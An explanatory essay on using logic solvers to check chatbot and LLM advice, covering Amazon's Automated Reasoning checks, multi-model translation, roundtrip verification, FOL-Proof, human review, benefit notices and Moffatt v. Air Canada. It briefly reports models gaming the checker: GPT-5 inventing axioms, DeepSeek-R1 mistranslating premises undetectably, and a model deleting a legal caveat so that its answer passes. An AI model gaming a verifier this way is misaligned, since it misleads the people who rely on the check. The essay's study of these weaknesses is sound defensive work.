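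1. An LLM translates the step into a formula with the vocabulary from earlier steps. If a word is missing, the LLM adds a new predicate or quantity and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, the system marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks the formula against everything established so far. If the two contradict each other, the system marks the step as a contradiction. If the formula already follows, the step passes.
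3. Otherwise, an LLM proposes premises that would support the step, taken from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that contradict what it has already established.
4. The solver checks whether the step follows with the new premises. If it does not, the system marks the step "ungrounded".
5. As an option, another LLM judges whether each premise is acceptable.

In one example, a benefit goes to children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. One reasoning step is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. To derive this from his birth year, the system must add the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The final step, that he qualifies, then needs only the rule from the document.

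Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction if the step had wrongly put Charlie at no more than 15. This isn't correct for the premise they state, which only limits his age to 18 and so allows him to be 15. The step would be ungrounded instead. To find a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that he turns 18 that year.

The researchers tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, for three sets of questions.

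| Questions | Answers that were correct | Chains that passed with no added premises | Chains that passed with added premises | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, artificial rules and facts | 75.8% | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ, biomedical research | 81.4% | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA, US tax law | 80.0% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Almost no reasoning passed without added premises. When premises were added, answers whose reasoning passed were more likely to be right, but most correct answers still failed. For the tax questions, 80% of answers were correct, but only 13% were both correct and verified. Most failures came from ungrounded steps.

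Advice can pass the check and still be wrong if the premises are wrong. For the tax questions, an LLM judge accepted 94% of the premises that the system attributed to the source text and 84% of those it attributed to common sense. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system proves only that the formulas follow from the premises, and that either could be wrong.

One of their tax examples shows two ways this can go wrong. Alice, an American employer, paid Bob for agricultural labour, and the question is whether a section on agricultural labour applies to his employment. The model's reasoning included a caveat that "there might be jurisdictional implications". The system marked this step untranslatable because it expressed a possibility. After receiving that feedback, the model deleted the caveat, and the new version passed. The benchmark counts the answer as correct, but in real advice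 Alice might have consulted a lawyer because of the deleted caveat.

The system also added the premise that the section covers anyone who does agricultural labour, and labelled this premise common sense. The premise is actually a rule of law, and it nearly settles the question by itself. A reader who trusted the label would have no reason to check the premise against the statute.

Adding a predicate for "claiming a refund affects the return flight" to the vocabulary would help with the refund answer. The system could then translate the chatbot's reassurance. No rule would support it, but the report could show it as an unsupported claim instead of omitting it.

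### Which assumptions a checker may add

A checker that adds no unstated assumptions will fail a lot of good advice, as the third column of the table above shows. It can also misstate the law. Wang and colleagues point out that people understand contractual duties to exclude illegal conduct, even when the contract doesn't say so. A strict encoding of a courier's contract would require the courier to speed if that were the only way to deliver on time. Lawyers draft for readers who fill such gaps, so the ordinary reading may be more faithful to the contract than the strict one.

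The case for strictness is that the solver treats every premise as certain, whoever supplied it. Any conclusion can be made valid by adding the premise "if these facts are true, so is the conclusion", and the premise about agricultural labour comes close to this. An LLM that may add whatever premises the advice needs will therefore let bad advice pass as easily as good advice. A developer can't solve this by telling the LLM to make only the assumptions that any lawyer would make, because trained annotators disagree about which assumptions those are.

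The encoder can write an assumption into the rules once, where people can review it, if it is true for every customer. Examples are that speech is a form of disclosure and that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. The encoder can also add legal background, such as the exclusion of illegal conduct, but someone with legal authority should approve it and record a source. Whether a passenger took her flight differs between customers, so that fact has to come from her or from the airline's records. If the chatbot had left out "if you didn't take it", and the LLM translating its answer had added the assumption that people who want refunds didn't fly, the solver would have approved incomplete advice.

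*RvLLM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking chatbot answers against experts' rules, offers a choice between two levels of filling in values that a rule needs but the chatbot's answer lacks. One example uses the rule that if x > y and z > 0, then x × z > y × z. The chatbot has compared 15.2 with 15.12, which supplies no z. At the first level, the system skips the rule and finds no error. At the second, an LLM picks 10 for z, and the system can ask the chatbot to compare 15.2 × 10 with 15.12 × 10 and check whether its two answers agree.

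Filling in the number is safe because the rule holds for every positive z. Zhang and colleagues also use an example based on Singapore's ban on chewing gum on railway premises, in which Alex's gum flies out of his mouth on a train and lands on a stranger's shirt. There is no information in the story about whether the stranger is chewing gum, so the system records "unknown". Filling in "true" would mean accusing the stranger of an offence without evidence.

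For assumptions that depend on legal judgment, Wang and colleagues propose showing a lawyer the smallest set that would change the result. In the non-disclosure agreement that limits use of information to the purpose of its disclosure, the lawyer would be asked whether the agreement states that purpose. The lawyer could answer from the document without reviewing the whole encoding. But the solver can choose only from candidate assumptions that a person or an LLM has written, and these must not include any that merely restate the conclusion.

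Amazon's product reports the gap instead of filling it. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product highlights unstated assumptions when an answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't address all the relevant rules. If the chatbot had told the passenger only that she could get a refund, the product's report would include a scenario where she flew and one where she didn't. The chatbot could then add the missing condition to its answer or ask her whether she flew.

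## Checking a translation when no correct one is on file

If a chatbot's answer about refunds is translated into the wrong formula, the solver checks advice the chatbot never gave. Comparing the formula with a correct one would reveal the error, but nobody has written a correct formula for a message the chatbot has just produced. Even the answer keys in research datasets are unreliable. FOLIO and MALLS are two widely used collections of English sentences paired with formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's validation set and 42% of MALLS's test set. Correcting them changed language models' measured performance by up to 23 points.

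A language model used to check whether the formula matches the sentence can miss a mistranslation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes experiments in which models translated a reasoning problem in one step and proved the conclusion in another. GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, which the researchers could detect by comparing the outputs of the two steps. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated the premises, and a language-model judge could not detect this. Other researchers have looked for checks in which a solver compares formulas.

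### Comparing several translations

Amazon's checker has several LLMs translate each exchange independently. It then calculates a confidence score as follows.

1. Each model writes its own translation, which contains one or more pairs of premises and a claim.
2. For each pair, the solver tests which of the translations entail "if these premises are true, so is this claim".
3. A translation that passes this test counts as support unless it also implies that the premises are false. Without this condition, a translation that ruled the premises out would support any claim about them.
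4. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the pair.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the system reports the translation as ambiguous. By default, every model has to support the pair.

In symbols, a translation T supports premises P and claim C if T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P.

Suppose a passenger writes, "My flight was six hours late and I didn't take it. Can I get my money back?" The chatbot says yes. Two of three models translate this exchange into the premises `(= departureDelayHours 6)` and `(not didTravel)` and the claim `isRefundEligible`. The scores then depend on how the third translation differs.

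| Third model's translation | Confidence in the other two models' version | Confidence in the third model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that she is not eligible | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Gives the delay as 360, in minutes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Leaves out the delay | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Adds a premise that she applied online | 2/3 | 3/3 |

In the first two rows, neither version reaches the default threshold. The system reports an ambiguity and shows both versions, along with a scenario where they differ. If the airline lowered the threshold to two-thirds, the majority's version would go to the solver, which would return "valid".

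The last two rows are less obvious. AWS describes the score as the share of models with equivalent interpretations, but the algorithm that Bayless and colleagues published tests for entailment. If a model leaves out the delay, its translation amounts to "anyone who did not travel gets a refund." This entails that someone who did not travel after a six-hour delay gets one, so the careless translation supports the careful one. The careless translation still produces an ambiguity finding. AWS ranks ambiguity as the worst result, so an application that uses only the overall result would hold the answer back.

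Redundant translation catches slips that one model makes and another does not, and it exposes flaws in the vocabulary. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a policy with two items for length of service, `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, which leads models to disagree about which to use. Models may also enter an interest rate of 5% as 5 or as 0.05 if the description does not specify a format. If the message itself is unclear, as in "Can they take leave?", the application should ask the user what it means. AWS recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

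These extra translations took Bayless and colleagues' system an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer. They reduce false approvals but also make the system reject more correct advice.

### Mistakes that translators share

Redundant translation, like comparing encodings of a statute, misses any error that every model makes, and sometimes the vocabulary makes such an error likely. If the passenger meant that her flight *arrived* six hours late but the vocabulary has no item for arrival, all three models may write `(= departureDelayHours 6)`, and the confidence score would be 1.0. If the flight left only four hours late, she does not qualify under the airline's five-hour rule, but the solver would return "valid".

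Models also tend to make the same mistakes even when the vocabulary doesn't force them to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

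The pattern was stronger in a test of Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These figures may overstate the problem for translation, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers for models to agree on. Requiring unanimity is safer than taking a majority vote, since one model that translates correctly is enough to block the others' mistake. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. But Amazon's checker used only three models in Bayless and colleagues' tests, which leaves fewer chances for one to correctly disagree.

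### Training a translator on agreement

Agreement can also help to train a translator. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, had a large model, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, translate each text ten times. A solver put logically equivalent translations into the same group. The researchers then measured how spread out the translations were, using entropy:

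`entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ`

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the probability. With natural logarithms and ten equally weighted translations, the entropy is 0.33 for a nine-to-one split, 0.69 for an even split between two groups, and 2.30 when each translation is in its own group.

When entropy was low, the researchers kept a translation from the largest group. When it was moderate, a language model chose between the two largest groups. When it was high, they either merged the top two translations or discarded the example. They used the selected translations to train Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and tested it on FOLIO.

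| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | First translation matched the answer key | At least one of ten matched |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the large model's translations | 39.9% | 50.3% |
| Training on translations selected by agreement | 44.1% | 55.2% |

The trained model was also about four times as fast as Claude, with a median time of 4 seconds instead of 17.

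Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, and selecting by agreement added four or five points. Agreement is only a rough guide, as a separate comparison with lower overall scores shows. At least one of the trained model's ten translations matched the answer key for 31.5% of examples, and the largest group of agreeing translations matched it for 25.9%. The largest group therefore usually contained a match when there was one. For more than two-thirds of the examples, none of the ten matched, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. Some of these mismatches may be due to errors in FOLIO's answer key.

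This training makes a translator more consistent, but it cannot remove a mistake that the large model makes every time. Low entropy would make that mistake look like a reliable example, and the small model would learn it. Agreement among several small models trained on the same translations would then be weaker evidence than agreement among models trained separately.

### Translating to logic and back

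Roundtrip checking looks for translations whose meaning changes when a model puts them back into prose. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies it to individual legal rules.

1. An LLM translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, an LLM translates the formula into prose without seeing the original rule.
3. In a third call, an LLM translates this prose into a new formula.
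4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are, the rule passes.
5. If they differ, an LLM reads both formulas and both pieces of prose and identifies the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, repeats the later ones and tests again, up to three times.

The researchers tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared repairing one step with starting again from the original rule. The table shows the share of rules that passed.

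| Rules | Model that translates and repairs | Model that finds the faulty step | No repair | Starting again | Repairing one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
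| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1% | 85.5% | 94.7% |

Repairing one step worked well only when the model could identify the faulty step. When the researchers told GPT to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault, it marked the first translation as faulty in 83% of rounds for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. When they told it to consider all the steps together, those figures fell to 9% and 16%. Repairing one step gave Claude a small advantage on the wildlife rules, but this disappeared in two repeat runs.

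To test whether passing was related to meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, much smaller model compare the original rule with the prose from step 2. They counted a rule as having "drifted" if that model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among failing rules as among passing ones, depending on the model and the area of law. Across the four groups in which one model did all the work, 31% of failing rules and 15% of passing rules had drifted.

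Repair was designed only to produce equivalence, so it could have made the formulas agree without making them right. There is little sign that it did, because the drift rate among passing rules was also 15% before any repair. But the measure is noisy, and some groups of failing rules were very small. The highest of the four drift rates, 45%, is five rules out of 11.

One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's first formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 passing formulas were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 failing ones. The other four each had a minor detail wrong.

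Many failures are therefore false alarms about the formula that a checker would use, because the solver compares the first formula with the last, not with the original rule. For the same reason, a wrong first formula can pass. Suppose a policy requires a delay of "at least five hours" and the first translation has "more than five hours". If the next two translations are perfect, the last formula will also have "more than five hours", and the rule will pass. A failure directly shows only that meaning changed between the first formula and the last. It is evidence of an error in the first formula mainly because a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate again.

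In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often a roundtrip misses errors of this kind. They took correct formulas from ProofWriter, a set of artificial reasoning problems, and made one change to each, such as removing a "not" or reversing an "if". A roundtrip with Qwen2.5-7B accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and the test adapted the general idea rather than reproducing Amrollahi and colleagues' system. But a better model could miss even more of these errors, because it would reproduce the altered formula more accurately.

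Roundtrips are more useful for finding rules that need an encoder's attention. No repair method worked for 26 of the Texas rules. For some, the vocabulary lacked a necessary predicate. Others had nested "and" and "or" conditions, or a threshold that depended on another quantity. Exceptions also led to errors when step 2 restated them positively and step 3 then encoded the opposite meaning. Because the system handles each rule separately, it can miss a definition or exception in another section.

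### Deriving meanings from a grammar

Clark and Katz's own method brings the original sentence back into the comparison. Instead of asking an LLM what a sentence means, they use the English Resource Grammar, a detailed description of English that linguists wrote by hand. Their example is "Every student saw a teacher", which has two possible meanings:

```
∀x (student(x) → ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ saw(x, y)))
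∃y (teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → saw(x, y)))
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". In the first formula, each student may have seen a different teacher. In the second, there is one teacher whom all the students saw.

1. The grammar produces every analysis of the sentence, up to a limit.
2. A program lists the possible orders of words like "every", "some" and "not" in each analysis.
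3. Fixed rules turn each result into a formula. If the rules do not cover a construction, the program skips that result.
4. The program matches the names in the LLM's formula with words in the sentence, and a solver compares the LLM's formula with each derived one.

The system certifies the LLM's formula if it is equivalent to at least one derived meaning. It rejects the formula only if a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

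On formulas with one deliberate change, FOL-Proof made no errors in more than 60,000 cases from three datasets. About half of the cases came from artificial problems about invented categories. The researchers built one of the datasets, LongFaithCheck, from long sentences to make it difficult. On that dataset, an LLM judge using Qwen accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the altered ones.

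FOL-Proof was also tested on translations written by three small LLMs and on whole reasoning problems. In the second test, a program answered a problem only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise.

| Dataset | Decisions on LLM translations that matched the answer key | Reasoning problems answered |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 100% | 25.5% |
| RuleTaker | 99.9% | 70.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.7% | 56.7% |
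| LongFaithCheck | 99.7% | Not tested |

Every answer was correct, but one uncertified sentence was enough to prevent an answer to a problem. Coverage was low partly because the translators produced wrong formulas, which FOL-Proof should reject. But FOL-Proof also abstained on 22% of ProofWriter's own correct formulas. The 100% in the table covers only ProofWriter sentences in the English that the system supports.

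Judged by the answer keys, FOL-Proof wrongly accepted 10 translations on LongFaithCheck and 42 on PrOntoQA. In each case the formula matched a meaning that the grammar allows. All 42 PrOntoQA cases came from sentences of the form "As are not B", which normally mean that no A is B, but the system also accepted "not every A is B". Five of the LongFaithCheck cases had the form "Some A is not P", which the system accepted as "no A is P".

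Clark and Katz point out that accuracy would be 100% if all these cases counted as genuine ambiguity, but they acknowledge that speakers would not ordinarily intend some of these meanings. Advice should be checked against the intended meaning. If a policy reads "Some fare is not refundable" but is encoded as "No fare is refundable", the solver will approve a chatbot's refusal of every refund.

The method also has a narrow range. It excludes words like "may" and "must", most expressions of time, pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, and many relative clauses. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it cannot express a calculation like the park's admission fee. It does not recognize synonyms. A formula with `isRefundEligible` would not match "you can get your money back" unless someone added a convention linking the two. Clark and Katz had to prepare such conventions for each kind of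 text. For now, FOL-Proof is better suited to simple statements with "every", "some" and "not" than to a whole refund policy.

### What human review adds and costs

People who know a policy can choose the intended meaning, which none of these checks can do. When Bayless and colleagues reviewed an airline's refund policy, they had to consider how it applied to a death on the day of travel instead of before it, which the policy leaves unclear.

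The review took several person-hours. On 62 test items, it cut wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct advice approved from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were kept out of the review, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

Longer documents take far more time to review. Amazon's system produced 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. At two minutes per rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours, not counting the time needed to check how they interact. To help experts who do not read formal logic, AWS provides a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the statements in the document that support it.

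People also miss errors in formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal constraints would always lead a robot team to win a game of capture the flag. They chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the constraints, which helped when the constraints were valid, but they gave more wrong answers than right ones when the constraints allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods did better but were often overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

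That task was harder than comparing one rule with one sentence, because the participants had to imagine every way the game could go. People reviewing a list of mostly correct rules may still tend to approve them. Siu and colleagues recommend improving training and presentation, and testing the changes on people. Asking reviewers to work out the result of a specific case before they see the solver's result may also help, because they have no answer in front of them to approve.

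Automatic checks can reduce how much people have to review. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, LLMs picked out the formulas most likely to be wrong. With the best settings, a human annotator reached 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of the FOLIO examples and 5% of the MALLS examples.

A company could similarly send its reviewers the translations on which models disagree, but the reviewers would never see the mistakes that all the models share. They therefore also need to check a random sample of the translations on which all the models agree. If they find no errors in 300 of these, and their judgments are right, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such translations are wrong.

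## What a valid verdict covers and what it misses

AWS's developer guide *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes a chatbot answer that the solver finds "valid" as proven correct "given the premises and your policy rules". Even if the LLMs translated the answer faithfully, the premises may be false, the rules may be incomplete, and the proof covers only the claims that reached the solver. A customer who sees "valid" next to an answer will probably assume that all of it is true and that she can act on it.

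### A fake doctor's note

AWS's documentation includes the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." AWS warns that the system might find this valid if the vocabulary has no item for whether the note is fake. A rule like this one would have that effect:

`(=> hasDoctorsNote maySubmitLate)`

The LLM sets `hasDoctorsNote` to true and drops "fake" because the vocabulary has no term for it. The claim then follows. AWS says that the system will "likely" list the fake note among the premises it could not translate, and that developers should treat this as a warning sign.

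An encoder who learns of the problem can add the missing item:

`(= maySubmitLate (and hasDoctorsNote noteIsGenuine))`

The same sentence now gives "invalid". But this catches only students who admit the note is fake. If a student writes "I have a doctor's note", the LLM may leave `noteIsGenuine` without a value, which gives "satisfiable", or assume it is true, which gives "valid". Someone would have to call the doctor to find out whether the note is genuine.

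Applications can easily hide the warning about untranslated text. The sample code in AWS's guide picks out the worst finding but ranks untranslated text as better than "valid", so if one claim passes and the system cannot translate the rest of the answer, the code labels the whole answer "valid". The check may also fail to run. Two of the three ways of calling it require the developer to mark the text for checking. If she forgets, the request still succeeds, and only a zero in a usage field shows that nothing was checked.

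### Official guidance that simplifies the law

The law professors Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied automated tools that US agencies use to explain the law, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks fixed questions and then gives an answer, and Emma, the immigration service's chatbot. Both tools gave only answers that officials had approved in advance. The answers could still mislead people, and several would have passed a formal check.

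In one of their examples, the parents of a college swimmer want to know whether her scholarship is taxable. The tax assistant asks how much of it was payment for services required to receive it. The university expects her to stay eligible for swim meets and may ask her to attend fundraising events, so the parents choose "All", and the tool tells them that the scholarship is taxable. That conclusion follows from their answer, which a solver would accept as a premise like any other. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would not cancel it when the student cannot take part. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, points out that such questions look like questions of fact but call for legal analysis.

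A checker can detect some omissions. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes a parental leave policy that requires a year of service and a form, HR-101. If a chatbot tells an employee with two years of service that she qualifies but doesn't mention the form, the verdict is "satisfiable". The checker detects this omission because whether she qualifies depends on the form.

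Emma's best-known failure is of another kind. A permanent resident wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative and asks whether she can leave for that long. Emma answers that trips of under a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of six months to a year normally interrupts the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen, unless she can convince the authorities otherwise. In simplified form, the two rules are:

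```
(=> (< monthsAbroad 12) keepsResidentStatus)
(=> (and (> monthsAbroad 6) (< monthsAbroad 12))
    interruptsContinuousResidence)
```

The claim that she keeps her status is valid even though the encoded rules include the one that should worry her. The interruption is another consequence of the trip, not a condition for keeping her status, so it doesn't affect the solver's verdict. A program could query the solver for other consequences of eight months abroad and list those the answer left out. In a large rulebook that list could be very long, and someone would have to decide which items matter to a person in her position.

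A correct statement of the rules can also be poor advice for the person who asked. Blank and Osofsky describe a resident with a weakened immune system who spent more than a year of the pandemic at a family cabin in Canada. Emma's answer implies that she could lose her status after an absence this long. In practice, border officers judged such cases individually and took the travel restrictions into account. A lawyer could have explained this, but a resident who relied on Emma might never have tried to return.

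A valid verdict doesn't rule out misleading wording. In an example that Cauble discusses, an employee asks the tax assistant whether the cost of a business degree is deductible. The answer first treats the cost as deductible and later adds, almost as an afterthought, that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses. An employee who stops reading after the opening lines would wrongly believe that the cost is deductible. An LLM might correctly translate the whole answer as "deductible, unless you are an employee", but the formula would be the same if the exception came first, because logic doesn't record order or emphasis.

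The wording may also change after the check. Emma answers in English and Spanish, but AWS's product supports only US English. An agency that checked an English answer and then translated it would publish Spanish sentences that no solver had tested. The same applies to an answer shortened after the check to fit a chat window.

Officials had reasons for keeping answers short. One told Blank and Osofsky that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". In the agency's tests, users asked follow-up questions that the text in front of them had already answered. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) uses its title word for clear, simple explanations of the law that neither point out its complexity nor reduce it.

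Some simplifications are harmless. According to Emma, visas for fiancés of US citizens exist to speed up immigration. In fact, they let people enter sooner and wait inside the country for a permanent visa, which may take just as long to get. Blank and Osofsky think this simplification is unlikely to mislead anyone in a way that matters. If the encoded rules covered the length of the whole process, a strict check would not approve Emma's sentence, but it would still approve the answer about eight months abroad, even though that answer could delay someone's citizenship.

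Encoded rules can inherit simplifications from their source. According to Cauble, agency officials often called their tools effective because the answers matched the agency's own summaries of the law. An encoder who works from such a summary will get "valid" verdicts for advice that repeats its omissions. This is risky for taxpayers because the IRS is not bound by its tool's answers. An employee who enrolled because of the tool's answer still could not deduct the tuition.

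### Checking agencies' explanations of benefit decisions

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026), first released in December 2025, describes a system that checks notices from public agencies. It uses the notices that counties must send when they grant, refuse or end benefits under CalFresh, California's food assistance program. Each notice has to explain the legal basis for the decision.

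1. OpenAI's o1 model translates each provision of the state's eligibility manual into a formula, which keeps a citation to the provision.
2. A program extracts the county's explanation, the outcome and the facts of the case from a published appeal decision.
3. The model translates the explanation into a formula using the same vocabulary.
4. An SMT solver tests whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome can all be true together. If they cannot, it lists a small set of rules that produce the conflict.

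The researchers selected 50 cases, ten for each of five topics. They made a second version of each by reversing the outcome, so that "your income is over the limit" became a reason for *granting* benefits. The last column of the table is an F1 score for naming the provision behind the original explanation.

| Topic | Original notices accepted | Reversed notices rejected | Naming the right provision |
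|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Student status | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Resources | 100% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Residency | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

The system was therefore right about 98 of the 100 notices, although the paper gives its accuracy as 97.7%. It consistently named the expected provision, so the low score for income suggests that it usually named about two others as well.

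Formal verification caught contradictions that the researchers had created, not mistakes from real notices. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that it reveals violations even when explanations seem reasonable to human readers, but they did not test human readers. Most people would probably notice that excess income is a strange reason to approve someone.

The test is also weaker than the one for "valid", because the system accepts any explanation that is consistent with the rules. The paper prints three of its rules, and none of them establishes that anyone is eligible. On those three rules alone, a county could refuse benefits because an applicant's income was *below* the limit, and the notice would pass. Amazon's checker would call that refusal "satisfiable". The full set of rules may prevent this mistake, but wherever the encoding has gaps, the test favours the agency because it accepts whatever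 the rules don't exclude.

Requiring entailment would not catch errors in the encoded rules, as the paper's main example shows. A man in San Diego received $2,678.41 a month from a part-time job and unemployment benefits. The county ended his food assistance because his income was over the limit, and the system accepted this explanation. The encoded rule makes every household above the limit ineligible, but according to the appeal decision, the limit does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member, or to some others that qualify by category. The man lived alone and was neither disabled nor over 60, so the rule gave the right result for him. A notice giving a 70-year-old the same reason would be wrong, but the rule as printed would still entail it. The paper also compares the man's income with $2,082, a limit for one of those special categories, instead of the $1,354 the county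 used, though his income was over both.

The printed rule for students errs in the other direction. The manual makes students eligible only if they meet an exemption, but under the formula every student has one. A notice that correctly refused benefits to a student without an exemption would contradict the formula, so the solver would reject it. Student status was the only topic on which the system made errors, though the paper doesn't connect those errors to the formula.

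Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that a rejected explanation does not prove the decision wrong, because the person may be ineligible for a reason the notice did not give. Their system is most useful for showing a claimant or her lawyer which provision to read before an appeal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot answer that cost a customer money. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a webpage that excluded requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction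 and did not get it. The tribunal held Air Canada liable.

Whether a checker would have stopped the answer depends on the text that somebody had encoded.

| Encoded source | Verdict on "you can apply after you have travelled" |
|---|---|
| The webpage | Invalid |
| A document that agrees with the chatbot | Valid |
| Both | Impossible, with the two conflicting rules listed |

The last result would have been the most valuable, because Air Canada would have discovered the contradiction between its own sources before a customer relied on one of them. Like the conflict in the refund policy, this result would have appeared only in a test about someone who had already travelled.

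Even with the webpage encoded, the translation would have needed care. The chatbot's sentence covered both people who still had to travel and people who had finished. If the LLM had joined the two groups with "or" in a single premise, the verdict would have been "satisfiable", because the webpage excludes only the second group. The vocabulary would also have needed the date of the *request*. Moffatt's trip had not begun when he asked the question, so a premise recording only that fact would not have revealed the conflict.

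An encoder also has to interpret "after travel has been completed". Moffatt applied on 17 November, after the flight to Toronto on the 12th and before the flight home on the 18th. If travel is complete only when the whole trip ends, the application was in time even under the webpage's rule. If each one-way ticket counts separately, it was late for the first and in time for the second. The tribunal did not discuss this. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the terms of its contract with passengers, but never produced the relevant part. An encoder would need that document too, because the webpage might misdescribe it.

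A checker's standard also differs from the tribunal's. Moffatt had to show, among other things, that the chatbot's statement was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading". A "valid" verdict is some evidence that a statement is accurate, but Emma's answer would also have been valid. The link to the webpage did not protect Air Canada from liability, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

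The award contains arithmetic errors of a kind that a solver finds easily. The tribunal gave Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, based on the difference between the price paid and the reduced fares. It listed the tickets at $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but used a total of $1,630.36. It also added $380, $62.12 and $22.11 to get $474.23 for the reduced outbound fare, when the sum is $464.23. Correcting both errors raises the damages by $20, to $670.88.

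### Named rules and unexplained scores

Even with all these limits, defenders of formal checking can argue that the alternatives are worse. An LLM judge might give Air Canada's answer a score of 93%, but nobody could use that score to locate the mistake. A formal check comes with the translated premises, the text it could not translate and the rules behind the result. The teacher can see that "fake" was left out. A lawyer for the 70-year-old can follow the citation to the income provision and find the exception. Air Canada's staff would have had two conflicting rules to compare.

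This argument is good when the error is in something the proof *used*, but weaker for omissions. The proof about eight months abroad would cite the rule on resident status but not the one on citizenship, because the proof doesn't depend on citizenship. Counterexamples have a similar limit. Amazon's system gives a counterexample with a "satisfiable" verdict. A "valid" claim has no counterexample in the encoded rules, so its report contains only a scenario in which the claim holds. The "valid" verdict, which users are most likely to trust, therefore gives them the least help in finding errors.

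The evidence also helps some people more than others. Cauble notes that well-advised taxpayers can recognize when official guidance does not fit their unusual circumstances. Similarly, a list of rules will be more useful to a benefits lawyer than to the person whose food assistance has stopped. The company or agency should therefore review the evidence, particularly the untranslated text, before it shows anyone an answer.

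### What to show beside "valid"

Amazon's system already returns most of what a user would need. Suppose an airline has encoded a rule like the one on Air Canada's webpage, and its chatbot tells a bereaved customer that she can apply for a reduced fare. The display could look like this:

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim that the solver tested | You can apply for the reduced fare. |
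| The facts it relies on | A member of your immediate family has died. You will apply before your last flight. |
| The source of the rules and its date | Our bereavement policy, as of 1 November |
| Any reading that affects the result | We treat your trip as complete when you land after your last flight. |
| What would change the answer | If you apply after that, you will not get the reduction. |
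| Anything the system did not check | "The fare will be about $380 each way." |
| Who can correct a mistake | The refunds team, with a phone number |

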